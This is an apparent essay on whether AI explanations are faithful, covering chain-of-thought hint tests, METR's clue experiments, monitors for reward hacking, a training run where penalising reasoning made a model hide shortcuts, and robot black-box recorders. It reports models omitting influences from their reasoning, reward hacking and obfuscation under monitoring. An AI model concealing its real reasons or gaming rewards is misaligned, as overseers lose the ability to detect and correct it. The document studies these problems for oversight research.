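Explanations can raise trust, but they seldom improve decisions beyond what AI advice achieves alone. If half the people in each study had an explanation and half did not, the correlation of 0.196 between explanations and trust would correspond to a *g* of about 0.4. That is more than four times Haag's estimate for accuracy, so explanations seem to raise trust much more than they improve decisions.

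Extra trust may even account for the small improvement in accuracy. If the AI is usually right, people who accept more of all its advice, right or wrong, will be more accurate without getting any better at noticing errors. For example, if the AI is right 75 per cent of the time, accepting 2.7 percentage points more of all its advice would raise accuracy by 1.4 points. That is roughly Haag's estimate, assuming a standard deviation of 15 points.

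A useful explanation could produce the same accuracy gain as one that only makes people accept more advice. Suppose one explanation raises acceptance of both right and wrong advice from this AI by 3 percentage points. Another lowers acceptance of right advice by 2 points and of wrong advice by 12 points. Each raises accuracy by 1.5 points, but the first increases overreliance and the second sharply reduces it. To tell them apart, researchers would have to pool acceptance of right and wrong advice separately, which none of the six analyses did. Haag lists trust calibration among the outcomes that accuracy does not capture.

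Haag estimates the effect of AI advice with explanations at 0.52 compared with no help and 0.09 compared with advice alone, which suggests that most of the improvement comes from the advice. A company that adds such an AI to a job people used to do alone will probably see a clear improvement, and may give the explanations too much credit for it.

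## Whether a system's stated reasons are its real ones

Whether an explanation helps people calibrate their trust depends partly on whether it is faithful, meaning that it gives the system's real reasons. Suppose an automated car makes 100 decisions, 80 by a sound process and 20 by a faulty one, such as mistaking a shadow for a kerb. If its explanations are faithful, perhaps 76 of the sound decisions and 4 of the faulty ones come with a reason that seems sensible. A passenger who hears a sensible reason can then be 95 per cent confident that the process was sound, because 76 of the 80 decisions with sensible reasons were.

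Now suppose a separate program writes the explanations and makes nearly every decision seem sensible, including 76 of the sound ones and 19 of the faulty ones. The passenger's confidence should stay at 80 per cent (76 out of 95), so any trust the explanation adds is undeserved.

### A misleading explanation of a bail model

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, deliberately built explanations of this kind. They had records of about 32,000 defendants released on bail in the United States, with 37 facts about each. They asked 47 law students which facts a model should use to predict whether a defendant would flee or commit another crime. The students objected most to race and gender, and they most wanted the model to use past jail terms and missed court dates. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that used race and gender and ignored jail terms and missed court dates.

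They also produced three explanations of the model, each a short set of if-then rules that matched the model's predictions for at least 97 per cent of defendants. Of the 47 students, 41 saw either the model's real rules or one of the explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Agreement with the model's predictions | Would deploy the model |
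|---|---|---|
| The model's real rules | 100% | 9.1% |
| Rules with race, gender, jail terms and missed court dates | 98.9% | 10% |
| Rules with none of these four | 97.3% | 70% |
| Rules with only jail terms and missed court dates | 98.2% | 88% |

All the students judged the same model, so its quality cannot explain the difference. Each group had only about ten students, but a rise from 9 to 88 per cent is too large to be due to chance. The students had also read a warning that the explanations showed correlations, not causes.

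The explanations could match the model so closely because other facts about a defendant can stand in for race. Lakkaraju and Bastani proved that even a perfect match does not make an explanation faithful. Suppose two measurements, *x*₁ and *x*₂, are always equal. The model predicts "risky" whenever *x*₂ is at least zero, but the explanation gives the rule as "*x*₁ is at least zero". The explanation matches every prediction while naming a factor the model never uses. Finding the real factor requires changing one measurement without changing the other.

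The remaining six students could question the program that produced the explanations, for instance about how the model treated defendants of different races. Only one would have deployed the model. Six people is a very small sample, but the result fits the argument that explanations people can question are safer than those they can only read.

### Looking up a reason or writing one

*Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (2020) describes how the kind of robot Winikoff had in mind, which acts on explicit beliefs, goals and plans, can log these along with its actions so that a program can later select an explanation from the log. If a kitchen robot stops wiping the worktop because it has registered a hot pan there, the log records the pan. The entry may be false, perhaps because a heat sensor is broken. The explanation is still faithful because the robot did stop for that reason, and the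 owner can use it to work out which part to check.

A full log would be tedious to read. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (Wang, Calandra and Klös, 2025) found that people wanted a kitchen robot to explain itself when it did something surprising, and that they preferred short explanations giving the robot's intention and the relevant circumstances.

A program can also work out an explanation from a robot's rules. *Generating Justifications for Norm-Related Agent Decisions* (2019) describes an agent that answers questions such as "Why did you buy the glasses?" The program checks that the agent did buy them and that it could have done otherwise. It then works out what the agent would have done instead and which rules that would have broken. This method assumes the agent follows its rules as well as possible, so a bug in the agent's planning could make the answer wrong.

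A language model generates an explanation the same way it generates an answer, a few characters at a time, without a list of reasons to look up. Many models write a chain of thought, reasoning that comes before the answer or action. This reasoning can affect the answer because the model generates the answer from text that includes it. But the reasoning may leave out other things that affected the answer.

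Researchers often treat chain of thought as an explanation anyway. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chain of thought treated it as a way to interpret the model. Among the papers on autonomous systems, 17 of 27 did.

### The hint test

Researchers can test a model's stated reasons by planting a reason and checking whether the model's explanation mentions it. The usual procedure has four steps:

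1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, adding a hint that points to a particular wrong answer, such as a statement that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B.
3. Keep only the cases where the model changed its answer to the one in the hint.
4. Count how many of the explanations in those cases mention the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of changed answers whose explanations mention the hint. If the hint changes 100 out of 500 answers, and 25 of those 100 explanations mention it, the model is 25 per cent faithful by this test. The other 75 explanations might argue for the hinted answer from the facts of the subject, although the model chose a different answer before it was given the hint.

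Chance can distort this figure, because a model may give different answers when asked the same question twice. If 10 of the 100 answers would have changed without the hint, and none of those 10 explanations mentioned it, the hint changed only 90 answers and the rate should be 25 out of 90, or 28 per cent. The test also leaves out cases where the hint strengthened an answer the model would have given anyway. An explanation that mentions the hint passes the test even if the rest of it is false.

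Other tests check whether the written reasoning affects the answer. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) summarises four that Lanham and colleagues developed in 2023. Researchers can ask for the answer without any reasoning, insert mistakes into the reasoning, reword it, or replace it with meaningless filler. If a serious mistake doesn't change the answer, the model probably wasn't using that part of the reasoning. A model could do well on these tests and still fail the hint test, because its answer might depend on both the reasoning and a hint that the reasoning leaves out.

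### Rates from 2023 to 2026

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They compared similar cases that differed in one biasing feature, according to the forum post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*. These features included answers attributed to an authority and patterns in where the right answers appeared, according to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026). The features changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning never mentioned them.

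In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used six kinds of hint to test two newer models trained to reason at length before answering. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that changed its answers 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length is not a sign of honesty. Further training that rewarded correct answers raised the rates only modestly before they levelled off.

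Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, using 498 questions and the same six categories of hint. The rates of mentioning a hint ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not do reliably better. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent, nearly twice its rate in the Anthropic study. Young's possible explanations are more explicit hints, changes to the model, and a broader definition of mentioning a hint. Rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

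Even within Young's study, the rates depended on the counting method. One method searched for phrases such as "the professor said" and passed only the unclear cases to a panel of three language models. The other used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the reasoning relied on the hint. The table covers the 10,276 answers that the five written hints changed.

| What the hint said | Claude Sonnet 4 | Phrases, then panel |
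|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| An expert believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's data includes this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five hints | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The gap is widest for the expert's opinion. Nearly all the explanations seem to have mentioned the expert, but only about half gave that opinion as a reason for the answer. The others may have mentioned it in passing and then justified the same answer on other grounds. A reader of those would know about the hint but not that it had changed the answer.

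Readers who see only a model's final answer learn much less about what influenced it than readers who also see its reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which hints changed the answers of 12 open-weight models. In 55.4 per cent of cases the model mentioned the hint in its reasoning but not in its answer, and in 11.8 per cent it mentioned the hint in neither. These figures imply that someone who read only the answers would have found the hint in about a third of cases, while someone who also read the reasoning would have found it in 88 per cent.

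Young found a similar gap and interpreted it as suppression. That may be too strong, since Young's prompts told the models to select one answer and did not ask what had influenced them. Either way, a company that shows customers only a short justification, and not the reasoning, hides much of the evidence about why the system chose as it did.

### Incomplete reasoning can still be useful

Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint test confuses incomplete explanations with false ones. A model's internal calculations run in parallel across a large network, and a short text can't describe all of them. When Zaman and Srivastava applied other measures of faithfulness to reasoning that had failed the hint test, much of it passed, and in some models more than half did.

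This is a fair criticism of the word "unfaithful", but it is less reassuring for someone deciding how far to trust an answer. If a model recommends a loan mainly because of an applicant's surname and its explanation mentions only income, the explanation omits the main reason for the recommendation, even if every sentence in it is true.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, made a more practical reply in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). It argued that a model can use a hint as simple as "the answer is A" without writing anything down, so it has little need to mention the hint. A model that needs several steps to use a hint probably has to write some of them out. Much of what overseers worry about, such as planning sabotage, would also take several steps.

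To test whether models' stated reasons are their real ones, METR gave three models mathematics problems that were too hard for them, together with clues of varying difficulty. One clue was an email saying that the answer was four more than the solution to a brainteaser about a donkey eating pasta. When a model got the problem right, it had almost certainly used the clue. METR examined 21,272 runs in which the models could not have used the clue without written reasoning. The model plausibly left out both its main steps and any mention of the clue in only three of those runs.

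METR gave models clues to the answers and counted their reasoning as faithful in a "relaxed" sense if it either mentioned the clue or showed how the model used it. In one of METR's invented examples, the clue is "7 + 8 × 2". The model writes that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. The dream is a false reason, but the arithmetic shows where the answer came from. By the stricter standard, which required mentioning the clue, the models were not reliably faithful even when the clues were hard.

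METR also gave another language model the problem, the reasoning and the answer, but not the clue, and had it judge whether the first model had used a clue. This detector correctly identified 99.3 per cent of the runs that used a clue and 96.2 per cent of those that did not. It did about as well on the simplest clues, which the first model often did not mention in its reasoning.

Even with rates this good, most alarms would be false if misbehaviour were rare. Suppose a model cheats in 100 of 10,000 tasks. The detector would catch about 99 of those and wrongly flag about 376 of the 9,900 honest ones, so roughly one alarm in five would be genuine. That may be good enough for an overseer who can investigate 475 alarms but not 10,000 tasks.

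The test probably also made detection easier than it would be in ordinary use. METR used an unnatural prompt to get the models to rely on the clues, which might have led them to mention the clues more often. A correct answer to a very hard problem also looks suspicious if the working doesn't support it, whereas a recommendation to hire someone or take a longer route has no such obvious mismatch.

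In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used one model to monitor another for reward hacking on coding tasks. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task properly, for example by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem. A monitor that read the model's reasoning could be far more effective than one that saw only its actions and outputs, even when the monitor was weaker than the model it monitored.

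### Penalties on written reasoning

Overseers who can find shortcuts by reading a model's reasoning may be tempted to train the model by penalising any reasoning that mentions them. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, described how Google accidentally did something similar when a penalty for taking shortcuts was also applied to a model's written reasoning.

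Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that was not part of any model Google released. Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often related words appeared in the reasoning, fell by 61 per cent, while features of the solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

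If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26 per cent, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from about 11 to 46, and mentioned ones would have fallen from about 89 to 80. An overseer who counted suspicious words would have thought that shortcuts had fallen by more than half, when they had risen by about a quarter.

In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grading process, the model discussed shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. This suggests that the penalty caused the change in wording. The exact percentages may differ for other models, since they come from one small run.

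Training a system not to show a warning sign in its written reasoning can remove the sign without fixing the problem. Overseers who want to use written reasoning as evidence should therefore avoid rewarding or penalising its content, and check it against what the system does. The same risk applies to explanations written for customers. Kim and colleagues found that people rated justifications for wrong answers as highly as those for right ones, so a company that trained its system on such ratings could make the explanations more persuasive without making them more faithful.

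A model's reasoning may become less informative even if it isn't graded during training. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that training on a flawed reward made reasoning less useful to monitors. On coding tasks, some of the reasoning shrank to short phrases that revealed little. Young reports that when Chen and colleagues trained models in settings that rewarded using hints, the models used the hints more but mentioned them less than 2 per cent of the time.

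New designs could also weaken METR's argument that complicated plans have to appear in writing. In September 2026, Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* relayed a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use recurrent depth, a technique that lets a model do some reasoning outside the usual written sequence, leaving overseers less of its reasoning to read. Researchers are therefore also examining models' internal calculations. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) translate these calculations into words as the model writes, and use the result to detect where the stated reasoning departs from them.

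Customers have little information for comparing models on faithfulness. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), no leading developer publishes a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some results but measure faithfulness differently, and Google DeepMind does not systematically include such tests in its safety reports. Outsiders can provide some of this information by testing models themselves, as Mayne and colleagues did with 18 leading models.

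## How a black-box recorder can answer "why did you do that?"

People who hear an explanation after the event usually have nothing to check it against. A record made while the system was acting would let them check it. *The case for an ethical black box* (Winfield and Jirotka, 2017) proposed that every robot and autonomous system should carry an "ethical black box", the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder, which would continuously store sensor data and data about the system's internal state. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) later explained that the box is called ethical because it would be unethical not to have one.

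Winfield and Jirotka argued that investigators need a black-box record to find out how and why a robot caused an accident and to establish who is responsible. They also argued that robots are unlikely to win public trust without the transparency a recorder provides.

Webb, Jirotka and colleagues argue in *Human-robot relationships and the development of responsible social robots* that flight recorders help to preserve trust in aviation because investigators use them to find the causes of accidents and draw lessons for a whole model of aircraft or the whole industry. This claim about trust differs from Winikoff's, because most people would never see the data from a robot's recorder, just as airline passengers never see a flight recorder's. On this account, passengers trust a system of investigation, which, like a certificate, does not help anyone judge a single decision. To help the person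 standing next to a robot judge what it just did, a program would have to turn the recorder's data into an answer that person can use.

### What the recorder stores

In simplified form, a robot has sensors, a program that makes decisions, and actuators, the motors and other devices through which it acts. The ethical black box records data from all three. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot affect what the robot does.

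Winfield and colleagues listed what a recorder should store for Pepper, a humanoid robot with 25 sensors and 20 motors. The list includes camera images, sound, touches on the robot's screen, its speech, battery level, internet connection and position. The recorder should also store the movement that the control program commanded from each joint and the position that the joint reached. If an arm keeps moving when it should have stopped, investigators can then check whether the program told it to stop. If it did, they should look for a fault in the arm; if not, they should look at the program.

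Ideally, the recorder would also store both the audio of each spoken command and the robot's transcript of it. Suppose a user says "don't bring the tea" and the speech recogniser produces "bring the tea". Investigators with only the audio might think the robot had recognised the command correctly but failed to follow it, while investigators with only the transcript would think the user had asked for tea.

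In *What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*, Winkle, Jirotka and colleagues (2020) expected a home-care robot's recorder to store the user's status as the robot perceived it. Answering a why-question often requires this kind of data, because a robot acts on what its software has concluded, whether or not that is true. For example, a robot that leaves someone lying on the floor may have classified them as asleep. Simple recorders don't store these conclusions. According to IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, data from the basic recorders in some driverless cars showed investigators what went wrong but not why.

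Robots also differ in how their parts communicate, so a recorder made for one may not work on another. *Deploying Robots in Everyday Environments* (2022) describes a recorder that deals with this by using a separate filter for each source of data. Each filter ignores insignificant changes, converts the rest to a common format and stores them. To move the recorder to a new robot, engineers would in principle only have to write filters for any new kinds of data and edit a configuration file. But they would have to decide beforehand which changes are insignificant, and an accident may show that they were wrong.

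### The 2022 draft standard

Investigators could work faster if every manufacturer stored data in the same format. Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, published a draft standard for this purpose, covering robots that interact with people. The team had already built and tested model recorders for two small robots, the e-puck and the MIRO, according to Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022). The draft specifies only which data to store and in what format. It has three types of record:

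- A single meta data record identifies the robot, its manufacturer and the recorder, and gives contact details for the person responsible for the robot.
- A single "data data" record gives the number of robot data records in storage and the dates and times of the oldest and newest.
- Many robot data records hold what the robot sensed, decided and did.

Each record carries the date and time and ends with a checksum, a short code for detecting errors. The draft also requires robot data records to include the time on the robot's own clock, in case it differs from the recorder's. These are some of the fields in the draft's sample record for a wheeled robot with eight infrared sensors:

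| Label | Stored value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| RD | | Robot data record |
| ebbD | 2022:04:20 | Date |
| ebbT | 16:40:20:000 | Time |
| irSe | 005:0.05 | Reading from infrared sensor 5 |
| irSe | 006:0.23 | Reading from infrared sensor 6 |
| irSe | 007:0.15 | Reading from infrared sensor 7 |
| decC | 0020:obstacle detected | Decision 20 (turn left) and the reason for it |
| chkS | CFA3569A | Checksum |

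A program could use this record to answer "why did you turn left?" with "because I detected an obstacle". An investigator could then check that answer against the sensor readings. Sensors 6 and 7 gave higher readings than the other six, which all read 0.05, and this is consistent with an obstacle near those two.

However, the draft makes the field for decisions and reasons optional, and a manufacturer that uses it may leave the reason blank. Optional fields make sense for cameras and touch sensors, which some robots don't have, but every autonomous robot makes decisions. Without that field, the sample record would show only that the robot was near something, and an investigator would have to guess why it turned.

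A stored reason may also explain little. Manufacturers or operators decide what each decision code means, and the reason can be any text. A manufacturer could store "safety precaution" after every decision and still comply. Robohub's *Back to Robot Coding part 2* (2021), which describes Winfield's code for an e-puck recorder, gives a more specific example, in which the robot turns left by 40 degrees to avoid an obstacle on the right. An investigator can compare a reason like that with the sensor readings and wheel movements.

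When the recorder is full, each new record replaces the oldest. The draft suggests recording movements and short-range sensors every two seconds, camera images about every ten seconds, and users' commands whenever they occur. That makes six routine records every ten seconds, so a recorder with room for 400 records, as in one of the draft's examples, would hold about 11 minutes of data. If the robot kept running for 15 minutes after an accident, it would overwrite its record of the accident. A full day of data would require about 52,000 records. At the image size in the draft's examples, these would take up a few gigabytes, which a small robot could easily store. Winfield and colleagues note that aircraft recorders typically hold 17 to 25 hours of data, and car recorders as little as 30 seconds.

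The interval between records also matters, because a robot moving at walking pace covers nearly three metres in two seconds, which is far enough to hit someone and move away.

The checksum lets investigators detect accidental damage. The recorder calculates it from the rest of the record, so if a fault changes a character, the two will almost certainly no longer match. But the draft specifies a non-cryptographic checksum, which doesn't prevent tampering. Someone who replaced "obstacle detected" with another reason could calculate and store a new checksum to match. To expose such a change, the recorder would need a code that depends on a secret key, or someone would have to keep a copy of the codes elsewhere. If the manufacturer holds the key, investigators still have to trust the manufacturer. Winikoff suggests protecting a recorder with separate hardware and encryption, and lists the problem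 among the open research questions.

### From recorded events to reasons

A phrase such as "obstacle detected" answers one question but not a follow-up, which might be why the robot thought there was an obstacle. To answer a series of questions, a program needs a record of events and how they led to one another. In *The "Why did you do that?" Button*, Koeman, Dennis and colleagues (2019) describe a prototype they built to do this for robots programmed with beliefs, goals and plans. In these programs, a belief is a stored piece of information, which may be false. A plan is a list of steps for responding to an event, with a condition that must be true before the robot can use it.

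The prototype records key events, such as when the robot gains a belief or a goal, selects a plan or performs an action. Recording changes takes much less computing than saving the program's whole state at every step, and programmers can still reconstruct what the robot believed at any moment. Suppose a robot that clears rubble produces these five events:

1. It starts with the goal of holding some rubble.
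2. It perceives that it is at square (5, 5).
3. It perceives rubble at square (5, 5).
4. It selects a plan for picking up rubble, which requires the robot and the rubble to be in the same square.
5. It lifts the rubble.

If the user asks why the robot lifted the rubble, the program searches back from event 5 for the most recent time the robot selected a plan that included lifting. It finds event 4 and answers that the robot chose the plan because it had the goal of holding rubble and believed it was in the same square as some rubble. The program stops there to keep the answer short. If the user clicks on the belief about the robot's position, the program goes back to event 2 and answers that the robot perceived it. Every chain of reasons ends with something the robot perceived or the programmer gave it at the start.

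Real records can mix events from different tasks because the robot may be working on several at once. The program therefore numbers each task and follows only the events that belong to the relevant one. It also uses a dictionary to translate code into words. For a drone that inspects oil rigs, Koeman and colleagues turned "enactRoute(route2, t2)" into "enact route2 with target t2", which is easier to read, though still not everyday English.

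The answers are faithful as long as the record is accurate, but they cannot go beyond what the robot perceived. If the robot was really at square (5, 6), pressing the button would reveal its false belief but not what was wrong with the position sensor.

Koeman and colleagues showed sample explanations to the drone program's developers, who thought operators would find them useful. The researchers did not test the button with operators. They cite stronger evidence from a tool built by Ko and Myers, which answers "why did" and "why didn't" questions about Java programs. Developers using it fixed faults substantially faster. Recorded events can help people find the cause of a fault. But a developer looking for one already knows that something is wrong, while someone living with a robot first has to notice that an action was odd enough to ask about.

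### A car that hits a pedestrian

An autonomous car contains several programs that work in different ways, and a fault in one can cause a bad decision in another. In 2024, Winikoff proposed giving each program its own recorder and an explainer program suited to it. The user would see a single interface, which would pass each question to one or more explainers and leave out of the answer whatever the user already knows.

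Winikoff illustrates the design with a self-driving car that has hit a pedestrian carrying packages. The car has three components. One handles sensing and control, including recognising obstacles and managing speed. Another applies rules for common situations, such as changing lanes. The third plans for unusual situations using three principles, in order of priority: avoid harming pedestrians, avoid damaging occupied vehicles, and avoid damaging empty vehicles and other property.

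An investigator asks why the car didn't stop. The answer is that another car was close behind and no alternative manoeuvre was possible. The investigator can question either part, and chooses the second. After further questions, the investigator learns that the car gave priority to avoiding the cars behind and beside it because the packages hid too much of the pedestrian for the image-processing software to recognise them as human.

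Winikoff does not spell out the questions in between, but they follow from the design. The explainer for the rules could report that a car in the next lane made it unsafe to change lanes. The planner's explainer could report that hitting the obstacle seemed the least bad option left. If the investigator asked why, given that avoiding pedestrians comes first, the answer would be that the planner had no information that the obstacle was a pedestrian. It would also refer to the sensing component, so that the interface could send the next question to that component's explainer.

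The planner applied sensible principles to false information. Engineers who heard only the first answer might have blamed the driver behind or changed when the car brakes, and the car would still have failed to recognise the next pedestrian carrying an armful of packages.

Winikoff has proposed this design but not built it, and some of the engineering problems are hard, such as deciding which explainer should answer a question. The interface could send the question to every explainer, with those that cannot answer returning nothing, or the car could label each action with the component that chose it. Neither method works neatly when several components contribute to one decision, as three did here.

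### Running the decision again

The explainer for the image-processing software has a harder task than the other explainers. A neural network does not select a plan because a condition is true, so its recorder may contain only an image and the label the network gave it. From this record alone, the explainer could report that the network failed to recognise a person, but not why.

Winikoff considers letting explainers query the components as well as read their recorders. The explainer could rerun the network on the stored image and on altered versions of it. If the network recognised a person once the packages were removed from the image, the packages probably caused the mistake. The hint test for language models relies on the same reasoning. Investigators can do something similar with an AI agent's recorded transcript.

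This method gives better evidence about causes than a stored reason does, but it requires a recorded image from the moment of the decision. A car at 30 miles an hour travels about 134 metres in ten seconds, so images saved at the interval in the draft standard, which is meant for slower robots, would probably miss that moment. The test must also use the version of the network that was driving at the time. If the manufacturer has updated it since, the test will show how the new version responds to the image. The original decision may also have depended on earlier images or other sensors, which the explainer would have to reproduce.

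An explainer that uses only the record avoids these problems and still works if the car is wrecked. But engineers have to predict which data it will need, so the recorder may have to store a great deal, most of which nobody will ever use. Winikoff mentions methods that save only key information and still let engineers rewind a program to any point, such as Koeman's, which did this for programs with beliefs and goals.

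### Recording the rejected options

People usually want to know why a system did one thing instead of another, even if they mention only one. The investigator who asked why the car didn't stop was asking a contrastive question of this kind. Answering it requires information about how the car could have chosen to stop and what prevented it from doing so. A recorder that stores only the chosen actions doesn't contain this information.

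Winikoff concludes that either the recorder must store possible alternatives or the explainer must be able to explore them with the component. For the car in the example, a record of the alternatives might look like this:

| Option | Expected result | Most serious harm expected |
|---|---|---|
| Brake hard | The car behind hits this one | Vehicles with people in them |
| Change lanes | This car hits the one beside it | Vehicles with people in them |
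| Slow slightly and continue | This car hits the obstacle | Property |

The planner chose to continue because damage to property is the least serious of the three. An explainer can use this record to answer "why didn't you change lanes?" The record also shows that the choice depended on one mistake. If the last entry had been "pedestrian", continuing would have been the worst option instead of the best.

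Some planners already work out such a table to decide what to do. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that receives its possible actions with notes on which ethical principles each would violate, and then picks the least unethical one. Engineers could record the alternatives just by saving data that the program already uses.

The why-button's record contains only some of the information needed to explain why the robot didn't choose another plan. It lists all the plans the robot could have used at a given moment and the one it selected. But it stores only the conditions that turned out to be true, so an explainer would have to work out why any other plan was unavailable. By default, the program picks the first usable plan in the order the programmer wrote them, so the faithful answer to "why this plan instead of that one?" may be that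 this one came first in the file, which would not help most users. Koeman and colleagues left why-not questions for later work, although Winikoff had already built a system that answers them for programmers.

No recorder can store every alternative. A planner that compares 50 options ten times a second goes through 1.8 million in an hour, and it could always have considered a slightly different turn of the wheel. A user may also ask about something the system never considered, such as sounding the horn. If the recorder kept a complete list of the options the car considered, the explainer could at least report that the horn was not among them, and an engineer might decide it should have been.

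### What IEEE 7001 requires

The engineering association IEEE has a standard for the transparency of autonomous systems, IEEE 7001, which IEEE (2022) published in March 2022. It sets out levels of transparency for five groups: users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, described a draft of the standard and gave shortened versions of the levels for robots. For users and investigators, they are roughly as follows:

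| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A device that records and plays back the situation around the robot |
| 2 | An interactive version of the manual | A time-stamped log of sensor data, user commands and actuator outputs |
| 3 | A function that answers "why did you just do that?" | The log also includes high-level decisions and follows an existing standard |
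| 4 | A function that answers "what would you do if…?" | The log also includes the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | The designers also provide tools for visualising the log |

Each level for investigators includes the levels below it, so a robot at level 4 also has everything in levels 1 to 3. A robot can have a why-button without an interactive manual, because the levels for users are not cumulative. A recorder that followed the 2022 draft standard but did not record decisions would reach level 2 for investigators at most.

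A system complies with the standard if it reaches level 1 for a single group, so a robot with a suitable manual and no recorder would pass. Manufacturers should choose higher levels if the risks call for them. In an invented example from Winfield and colleagues, a company designing a cleaning robot for hospitals decides to log the robot's decisions but not the reasons for them, and to leave out a why-button, because the robot has few behaviours and does not learn. That seems sensible for a cleaning robot. The makers of a care robot or a car would need to choose differently, but the standard leaves the choice to them.

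The levels for users and investigators are also independent, so a why-button does not have to use the recorder. A manufacturer could connect the button to a language model that writes plausible reasons. The standard's definition of transparency should rule this out, because it requires information to be honest and relevant to the causes of the behaviour. But an assessor cannot tell whether an answer is true just by pressing the button. They would have to compare answers with recorded data, or change the robot's situation and check whether its answers change accordingly.

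The standard's drafters disagreed about whether the system should only keep a log or also explain it. An explanation adds the system's own interpretation, which may introduce errors. Winfield and colleagues also warn that explanations can make people overconfident, and that they can reveal private information. For example, a toy that explained its behaviour to a visitor might reveal something about the child who owns it.

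### What nobody has asked the users

None of the work on these designs included an experiment in which people used a recorder's answers to decide whether to rely on a robot. The model recorders show that small robots can log their own operation, and the why-button shows that a program can turn a log into a chain of reasons. But Winikoff's argument about trust depends on what people do with those reasons. Winkle and colleagues wrote that even how to test a recorder in accident investigations was an open question.

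Experiments with other systems suggest that a recorder could help people, but that they may not use it. People can check an answer that comes from a log. In an experiment by Wang and colleagues, participants made better decisions with a faulty robot when they could see what each of its sensors had detected. But most of the people whom Kim and colleagues offered links to sources never opened one, and a button is just as easy to ignore. After months without trouble, the owner of a care robot may have forgotten that the button exists.

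To test the button, researchers could give it to only some users, occasionally make the robot act on a false belief, and measure overreliance and underreliance. They would also have to record how often people pressed the button, since its answers can help calibrate trust only if people request them.

### Reading the recorder without changing the robot

Winfield and colleagues list answering users' why-questions as one benefit of a recorder. They acknowledge in a footnote that this conflicts with the rule that data flow only from the robot to the recorder, because the robot's control system would have to read its own recorder to answer.

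The rule that a robot must not read its recorder while working protects the evidence. If the robot does read it, a fault in the recorder can affect what the robot does. For example, a slow search through the log might delay the command to stop an arm. After an accident, investigators would then have to treat the recorder as a possible cause as well as a source of data.

Engineers could avoid most of the conflict by running the explainer on a separate device. The robot would write to the recorder, the explainer would read from it, and the answer would appear on the user's phone, so no data would return to the robot. If the robot spoke the answer, it would have to receive some data, but that data could go straight to its loudspeaker without passing through the program that controls its movements.

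This solution works only for explainers that need nothing beyond the record. An explainer that sends new queries to a component has to send data into the software that runs the robot. Engineers could instead query a copy of that software on another computer, but they would have to keep an exact copy of every version in use. That is reasonable for an investigation that lasts weeks, but less practical for a user at home who wants to know within seconds why the robot has just taken away a cup of tea.

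## What recorders explained in staged and real accidents

Accident investigators try to establish what happened, why, and how to prevent a recurrence. Winfield and colleagues took these three questions from aviation, the railways and healthcare, and proposed a procedure for answering them after robot accidents. A recorder helps most with establishing what happened. The causes and remedies may lie outside the machine, for example in how a company trains its staff or what a regulator allows.

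Investigators in these industries usually keep their work separate from any attempt to assign blame, because people describe their own mistakes more openly if nobody can use the description against them. This separation has legal force in the United States. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the National Transportation Safety Board's report on a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, states that the board does not assign fault and that courts may not admit any part of the report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages over the accident. Lawyers may still want the same data that investigators use.

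Winfield and colleagues recommend using why-because analysis to find causes. Investigators list the facts, including things that should have happened but didn't, and link causes to effects. They test each link by asking whether the effect would still have occurred without the cause. Because witnesses can be wrong, investigators should check witnesses' accounts against physical evidence where possible.

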